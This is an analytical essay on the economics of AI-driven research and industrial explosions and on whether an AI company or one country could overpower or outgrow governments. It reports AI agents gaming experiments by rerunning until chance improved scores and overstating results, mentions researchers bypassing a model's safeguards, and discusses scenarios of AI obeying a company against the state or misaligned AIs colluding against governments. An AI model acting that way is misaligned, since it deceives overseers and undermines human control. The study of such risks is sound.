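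The condition is easier to satisfy for hardware. Historically, each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure in future, though probably still above one, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, and because physical limits are getting closer. In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design at all, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could prevent this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

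All these calculations describe a world in which AI does the whole job. A group of economists has asked whether progress is already feeding on itself while people still do part of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to software efficiency > 1

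The return to research is *r*. The other two quantities determine how much more research gets done when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort also rises by 1%, and only *r* matters. If human researchers remain essential, effort rises by less. With an *r* of 1.2, effort would have to rise by at least 0.83% to keep progress from slowing.

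Cunningham and colleagues then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by how much engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Progress was therefore below the threshold in September 2026, though the 9% figure appears to be rising. The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers' reports are weak evidence. The estimate is still useful because it gives sceptics and believers a number to watch.

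### From directing workers to building robots

Robots could make more than chips, and in *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument to the whole physical economy. They call it a rough research note, so its numbers are best treated as rough estimates.

They expect physical production to take off later than AI research and to grow more slowly at first. A company can copy a newly trained AI system millions of times almost immediately, but after perfecting a humanoid robot, it would still need years to manufacture millions.

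At first, AI would direct human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI watches and gives advice in real time. AI could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what each worker produces, that better-run firms could triple output, and that many office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains make a tenfold increase. This increase would happen only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

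The estimate assumes that AI can bring ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best. That may be true of technique, but a firm can also be more productive because it has better machines or a better location, which advice through an earpiece doesn't provide. People may also dislike being supervised every second, and in a democracy they can vote to limit it.

The explosion proper begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. A single machine need not be able to copy itself. It is enough if a network of factories can make every part of every machine in the network. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

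- *From factories.* The buildings and equipment of US manufacturers are worth about twice the value that those manufacturers add in a year. If they produced nothing but more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Running day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less.
- *From the cost of a robot.* A humanoid robot might cost $100,000 and do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But growth on this scale would require new factories, and building them in a hurry is expensive, which pushes the figure up to one or two years. Savings on human staff bring it back to about one.

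The main text therefore gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The difference matters politically because a legislature can do a good deal in a few years.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. 100,000 robots would become 51 million in just over five years.

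Eventually, very small machines might build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could then fall to days or weeks, because small things are generally quicker to make. As evidence, they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. These animals show that matter can reproduce itself that fast, but not that an industrial system could. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from falling costs, but their most optimistic version gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests the method is a poor guide to the late stages of the process.

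The nearer figures are also far from current experience. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and by 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Both numbers partly reflect weak demand for robots that cannot yet do much, so they would probably improve quickly if better robots became available. But to make more robots without human labor, robots would have to do more than one factory job well. They would also have to repair each other, mine the metals they are made from, and build the plants that make their motors. Any job that robots can't do will still require people and may limit the speed of the whole process.

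### How much AI research AI can do

The evidence for the software loop is much stronger. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought AI had made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic suspects the real gain was smaller.

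Claude is especially good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup was threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still choose the priorities and judge the results. A human stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

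Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend a night on a useless experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) therefore tested whether models could make discoveries. In their Epoch AI trial, two models had to invent a new way to improve an AI after its initial training. The benchmark was a method recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

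GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for time, because its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out.

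*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a less rigid test. The team includes Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the proponents of "AI as normal technology". The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human scientists and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

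The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. But their judgment was poor. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and when automated reviewers criticised the research, they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

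Both trials were small. Epoch AI used one human discovery as its benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. In the second trial, the graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. But other tests had similar results. When the AI company Prime Intellect had several models compete to speed up the training of an AI, the best ones did well by recombining known techniques, and none found a fundamentally new method. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

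Anthropic's reasonable response to such findings is that progress in AI seldom comes from brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at this. Even if people still chose the research directions, each could steer far more work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement towards a known goal.

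The most important unknown in the software argument is probably whether AI progress comes mostly from steady improvement or depends more on judgment. If it is mostly steady improvement, AI companies may already be close to automating the work. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If progress depends more on judgment, humans will still be part of the loop, and it will run roughly as fast as they can make decisions.

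The companies expect to take humans out of AI development fairly soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but they also have the best access to the evidence.

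### Scarce chips and slow economies

Even if AI becomes as good as the best researchers, its ideas would still need testing, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use today might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

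In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how serious the compute bottleneck is. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better. If it is close to zero, research needs thought and computing in nearly fixed proportions, and more thought alone adds almost nothing.

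Whitfill and Wu modeled the same industry in two ways. In their baseline model, researchers and computing replace each other easily, so an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks plausible. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution between the two fell to about zero, which makes such an explosion look nearly impossible.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already learn a lot about large models from experiments on very small ones, and that AI might get better at this. That is true for some questions, but methods that work in small models do not always work in large ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers on a problem about supervising strong models with weak ones, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One example is weak evidence,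 but failures like this would force an AI company to keep running large experiments.

Economists have a more general reason to doubt an explosion. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, each advance has made the next harder, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. This history alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI could supply the extra researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

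A harder objection concerns the tasks that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better software: efficiency, which lets the same chips do more AI research, and capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters if research tasks are complements, so that each limits the value of the others. For example, a company with ten million AI engineers but nobody who can tell a good research question from a bad one would mostly produce good engineering work on bad questions, and more efficiency would only produce more of that work.

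Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits could produce a spurt instead of an explosion. Suppose a process has two necessary steps that each use half of its computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing to zero, the process would still need half as much computing as before. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. The economists also think AI might accelerate only in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics, and leave most of the economy growing much as before.

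The best reply to the economists is that bottlenecks move. Davidson and three economists, including Anton Korinek, found in a 2026 model that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still cause an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. That result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or for how long. AI companies can also get around a chip shortage by using revenue from better models to buy more chips. The total number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

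Even if this reply is right, however, AI companies that have to spend their way out of a shortage can progress only as fast as factories, suppliers and the electricity supply expand. A chip shortage would then change who gets a say as AI develops, even though it would not prevent AI from becoming very powerful.

### Who would hold the power

In a software explosion, the leading company would already have nearly everything it needed. Forethought expects whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms to have control. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so the explosion would probably happen there. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, power could be concentrated in one country or even one company.

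Different companies can own the chips and the algorithms, which is a modest safeguard. Oracle, for example, could bargain with OpenAI over the chips in Abilene or refuse to renew the lease. But the chip owner would first have to notice a software explosion, which requires no new buildings or unusual deliveries and could be well under way before anyone outside the AI company knew.

An explosion that also depended on better chips would give other countries leverage over the leader. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply essential parts of the chip industry and whose governments could restrict exports. The United States would still be in the strongest position. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

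Forethought expects power to be spread most widely if progress also requires new factories, mines and power stations. China and the Gulf states could become more important because they have strong industry or can build quickly with few regulatory obstacles. Democracies might be at a disadvantage because residents can object to a mine or a power line.

A need for factories would help keep any single actor from being able to defeat all the others, which is one of the supports of democratic control. It would do less for citizens. If power is spread among a Taiwanese chip maker, a Saudi energy company and the Chinese state, it is held by organisations that American or European voters do not control, and some of them answer to no voters at all. Once robots can build everything, they can also do most of the jobs that give workers leverage, so the full industrial explosion could keep a balance between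 states while weakening the position of the people within them.

Suppliers would also have power only until someone could replace them. If a software explosion came first, the leader might use its AI to design simpler chip-making machines or better robots, and so spend fewer years waiting for other people's factories. This happens in Forethought's fastest scenario, in which software improves at least a millionfold before the physical loops get going. In a bumpier scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and the slower loops take over later. The leader would then have extraordinary software but still depend on its suppliers, perhaps for years, which would give a government that understood the situation time to use its remaining leverage.

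## Whether a company could overpower its government

After a software explosion, one company might have far better AI than anyone else, while the state still had the police, the army and control of the electricity supply. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the state's advantages might not be enough. Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, relies on four premises:

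1. The leading AI companies are only months apart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years.
2. When AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months becomes a much larger gap in capability.
3. People increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, and eventually only the best AI will do.
4. If one company alone has that AI, the police and the armed forces must rely on that company.

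Cotra observes that police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. She expects that defending against financial fraud, propaganda and drones will come to require AI too. If Anthropic pulled far enough ahead of other AI developers, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it.

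The leading company could then gain power in two ways. It could train its AI to obey the chief executive and then sell it to the government, which Cotra compares to staffing the whole government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls the weapons route plausible and says there is a "good chance" of a very large gap in capability. She also fears that misaligned AI systems in rival armies might cooperate against both governments, but her argument about companies does not depend on this. What follows assumes that AI obeys the company that built it.

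### What a three-month lead is worth

The premise about faster progress is easy to check with arithmetic. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in a three-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Two months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Week | 13 | About 8,000 times |

Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers are easier to interpret as software efficiency. In the top row, the leader can run 40% more AI workers than a rival with the same chips. The rival could make up that difference by buying 40% more chips, but no rival could buy enough chips to close an 8,000-fold gap.

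Even so, a factor of 8,000 may be less decisive than it sounds. Forethought estimates that 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would produce about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a factor of 8,000 is worth about 1.3 jumps. That is a very big lead in a commercial market, but it is much less clear whether it would let a company defeat an army, and no calculation of this kind can settle that question.

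Weekly doublings would also take a while to arrive. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes three months. The doubling time would then fall to a week after about two years if *r*, the return to research, is 1.2, or after about ten months if *r* is 1.9. A government that was paying attention would have some time to react, though the gap would be growing throughout.

The leader would still be only three months ahead of a rival on the same path, and the rival would catch up completely if software ran into physical limits. At one doubling a week, software would use up Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of improvement in about 40 weeks. So the leader would have to turn its advantage into something more durable, such as weapons or control of the chip supply, or stop the rival from following.

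The premise about defence is probably the weakest in Cotra's argument. It is convincing for conflicts that take place entirely inside computers, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all, and it may also hold for propaganda. But a government does not need highly capable AI to keep its most important systems off the internet, arrest a company's managers or cut the power to a datacenter. The argument works only if the company's AI can defeat these measures too, or if the government already depends too heavily on that AI to risk using them.

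### A company that outgrows the world

A company might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether one company could come to produce more than the rest of the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain a temporary lead by automating AI research before anyone else, then extend it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. But an economy also needs machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy enough of it.

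The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a competitor matched its AI. Davidson "generously" gives it $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months. If the stock doubles every month, it grows to:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That passes the $400 trillion held elsewhere. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, however. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI is about one year, and at that rate the company would have:

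$1 trillion × 2^(9/12) = about $1.7 trillion

A company with $1 trillion in assets would have less than half of 1% as much as the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. Even if the company's assets doubled every three months, it would have only $8 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, it would take between eight and nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime.

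Davidson later added a note that makes the scenario more plausible. He now thinks the relevant AI is the much more capable system that would exist just after a software explosion, rather than the first AGI, and that this system might design machines that reproduce much faster. He gives no new doubling time. A better design would help, but the company would still have to mine, ship and assemble materials about twelve times as fast as in his earlier estimate.

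Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't. A company can refuse deals that would help others catch up more easily than a country can, but its main disadvantage is that its factories have to stand on some government's land. Hadshar observes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, so growth on this scale would be conspicuous, and Davidson expects the government to have very strong national security reasons to intervene.

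Outgrowing the world is also much harder than overpowering one government. A company with a few trillion dollars of automated factories might be able to overpower a government if some of the factories made weapons. But it would have to hide the weapons, or persuade officials to tolerate them, until it had enough to win.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

To stop such a company, a government can prosecute it, tax it, break it up, ban its exports, send in police or soldiers, or take it into state ownership or control. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic.

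On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to the product.

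The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it.

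Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce used a power to tell a company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. A person who uses Fable sees its answers but never the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Claude's answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

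Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day.

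For now, the state is clearly stronger. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it had some of the best hacking software in the world, yet it withdrew Fable after a letter from the government. The company had reportedly resisted earlier requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove adds that Anthropic relies on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder during an open fight with the White House. A company with employees, customers and investors under American law has a great deal to lose by defying an American order, even one it might defeat in court.

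The episode is much weaker evidence about the company in Cotra's argument. Mythos could not have protected Anthropic from the police. The order also concerned foreigners' access, so it did not stop the company's American employees from using the models. A ban on sales would do little to a company that had decided to keep its best AI to itself and use it for weapons or further research.

There were also signs that others already depended on the company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos back. This is a mild version of the dependence Cotra describes, and it may partly explain why the controls lasted less than three weeks. But Anthropic had also met the government's immediate demand by training a filter that blocked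 the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

It is unclear whether the government's victory benefited voters. A single department acted by confidential letter, without a public explanation, on legal grounds that many lawyers found surprising. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was using regulation to punish a company it disliked. That is possible, but a grudge is probably not the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners,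 as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports.

### What the companies knew first

Six months later, it was the government that needed the companies' help. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned of newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages, payments and passwords secret. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found the weaknesses. Their researchers had done so separately while testing unreleased models.

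The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

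This case fits Cotra's argument better than the June withdrawal does, because the models were still inside the companies. For an unknown period, a few employees at two private firms had information relevant to the security of governments, banks and armies. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes the National Security Agency (NSA) as calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." An export order would have been useless against a company that kept quiet, because officials can't restrict something they don't know exists.

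The companies, however, reported the weaknesses and are now hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems. This is limited evidence of what a company would do if it expected to win a confrontation, because it comes from two companies in 2026, watched by a government that had recently shown it could shut off their products.

The case also does not show that either company could have overpowered anyone. A mathematical weakness may take enormous computing power to exploit, and the companies have not said how practical an attack would be. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew about some of the weaknesses.

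Two companies made such discoveries, so if one had tried to exploit its findings in secret, it would have risked the other finding the same flaws and reporting them. This protection exists because the leading companies are so closely matched, and it would disappear if one of them pulled far ahead.

It made little difference to the public which side had the upper hand, because company researchers and government officials decided together what everyone else would learn. They did not do this especially well. The NSA warned of a significant threat on the same day that three federal bodies jointly said they had found no immediate and widespread one. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Although there may be excellent reasons to keep the details of such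 a weakness secret, voters cannot judge how well officials handled a danger if they don't know what it was.

### Nationalisation

A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company seizing power. Linch also worries about this outcome, in which the executive branch might decide when companies can release models and even whose intentions the models should follow.

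American policy has already moved some way in that direction. An executive order in early June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would review frontier models. The order says it does not create a compulsory licence, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But after the Fable withdrawal and the limits on GPT-5.6, critics from different political traditions concluded that the system was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion.

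The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). A company that needs an official's approval before it can earn anything from a new model has a strong reason to give that official what he wants. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions, and that these could become a tool for restricting free speech. The promises Anthropic made in its June settlement may be sensible, but it made them just after the government had switched off its main product. It promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power.

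Full nationalisation would be harder than partial control. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could pass a law for AI companies, but that might take longer than a three-month lead lasts, and legislators would first have to know that one company was pulling ahead. The government could take partial control without such a law, at least while companies would rather cooperate than resist.

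Cotra and Linch are partly talking about different conditions. Linch is probably right as long as governments can see what the companies are doing and the companies still depend on government. Corporate rule becomes more likely if a software explosion is both very fast and well hidden. A government that took Cotra's warning seriously would have a good reason to do what Linch predicts.

If the government does take control, the armed forces and the police will still rely on a single set of AI systems, but the president, rather than a chief executive, will control those systems. Cotra's comparison to double agents would still apply with little change, because an AI trained to obey the president personally would be just as disloyal to the courts and Congress. Her proposed duty to train models to obey the law rather than the company would have to apply to the government too.

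Public control lets voters remove the president in charge, whereas they have no vote on who runs Anthropic, though an election may come years after the decisions that matter. Private ownership has a different advantage: a company's managers don't work for the government, so they are better placed to refuse its requests than the managers of a nationalised laboratory would be. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, and the resulting dispute went before two federal courts, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

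## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A government that took over its country's leading AI company would still have to deal with other governments, which together control most of the world's factories and raw materials. Some of them also have nuclear weapons. To prevail against all of them, the government would need AI more capable than any nation.

A country that outgrew all the others would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. If it used the advantage, it might create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-maker at the highest level. However, it may choose not to use the advantage. Countries could also form a singleton by agreement, for example as a democratic world government that can enforce its own laws.

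Nuclear weapons make it very hard for a country to gain a decisive strategic advantage by the obvious military route, which would be to use AI to design missile defences, drones or cyberweapons that leave its rivals unable to fight back. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney lists reasons to think that even an early superintelligence would struggle to remove this threat of retaliation. A nuclear state can keep its command systems off the internet, and an attack that disabled most of its missiles might still leave dozens of warheads.

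Tom Davidson's August 2025 essay for Forethought considers whether the country that leads in AI could grow until every other economy was tiny by comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected that because of nuclear weapons, a larger economy no longer translates into more power to coerce. Davidson acknowledged the oversight, but replied that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to prevent nuclear retaliation. If he is right, outgrowing other countries is more a slower way to reach military dominance than an alternative to it.

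### How a lead could widen

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it would still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, and its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

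His charts use this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − *k* × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose *k* is 0.001, and one country starts with an output of 30 and another with 20.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
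|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 300% | 59 | 5.9% | 51 |

Four months after the last row, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it has to fail before then, but it is still useful for describing the growth that comes earlier. Both countries follow the same path, with the follower always about 17 years behind. As growth speeds up, those 17 years contain more doublings, so the leader's output becomes a larger multiple of the follower's. A three-month lead between AI companies becomes a larger gap for the same reason.

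### Four objections

The table leaves out trade. Countries that trade share inputs and ideas, so they grow as a bloc rather than separately. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, their lead over it would grow from threefold to ninefold in ten years, given starting outputs of 75 and 25 and the same *k*. So a country can outgrow the rest of the world without trading only if it starts with more than half of world output.

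Davidson thinks the leading country in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose about eightfold, from 1% to 8%. A similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to roughly 70% or China to about two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half. A bloc of countries could reach a majority more easily. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, though they would lose that majority without Australia.

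No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States lost access to the Dutch firm ASML, for example, it would have to work out for itself how to make ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the loss of output might be large but brief. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would soon recover in an economy that doubles every year or even every week. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to decouple in order to get better terms.

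That reply depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the rest have 40%. If the leader's output falls to a third of its starting level and the others' falls only to a half, each side produces 20% of the original world total, and the leader no longer has a majority. The leader could easily lose more, since its growth would depend most on the latest chips.

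Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, whereas the others can imitate it, which is how China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the last century. AI seems especially easy to imitate. Davidson says that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, with one graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing, similar systems became much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and they can buy robots and take them apart.

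The leading country's own companies would help other countries grow. They would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials would be elsewhere. An American firm could earn a great deal by having its AI direct workers in existing German factories, and if it refused, an American or Chinese competitor might take the deal. The first advanced robots would then be built in Germany, where they would build the next ones. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, which would lower American output to raise America's share of world output.

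The last objection is that excluding others sets a precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If the 51 foresaw this, they might prefer never to start. Davidson has two main answers. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its own regions or companies from splitting off.

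Davidson thinks the leading country, either the United States or China, likely could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would work.

### A small country with a lead of months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson worries too much about copying. He argues that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer at a human pace. If one country is progressing 100 times faster than normal and its rivals still need a year to understand a captured robot, their copy will be obsolete before it works. Leaks should also become rarer, because once AI does the research, there will be no human researchers to hire away or bribe.

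Kokotajlo therefore thinks a much smaller country, perhaps even Israel, could outgrow all the others if it entered the intelligence explosion about six months early and nobody attacked or blockaded it. At 100 times normal speed, six months would bring 50 years of military progress. But he withdrew one version of this scenario after working through it. In that version, Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, so the Americans would catch up fairly quickly.

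Davidson replied that followers would have capable AI too, so copying would also speed up. Other companies would also have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could wait six months and do business with the second-placed country instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence might hack ASML, buy it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep their most valuable knowledge offline and in people's heads.

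The scenarios come close to agreeing that one country would outgrow all the others if it could own more than half of the world's useful machinery before its lead ran out. If that lead lasted six months and the other countries' machinery did not increase, the leader's starting share would determine how fast its own machinery had to multiply.

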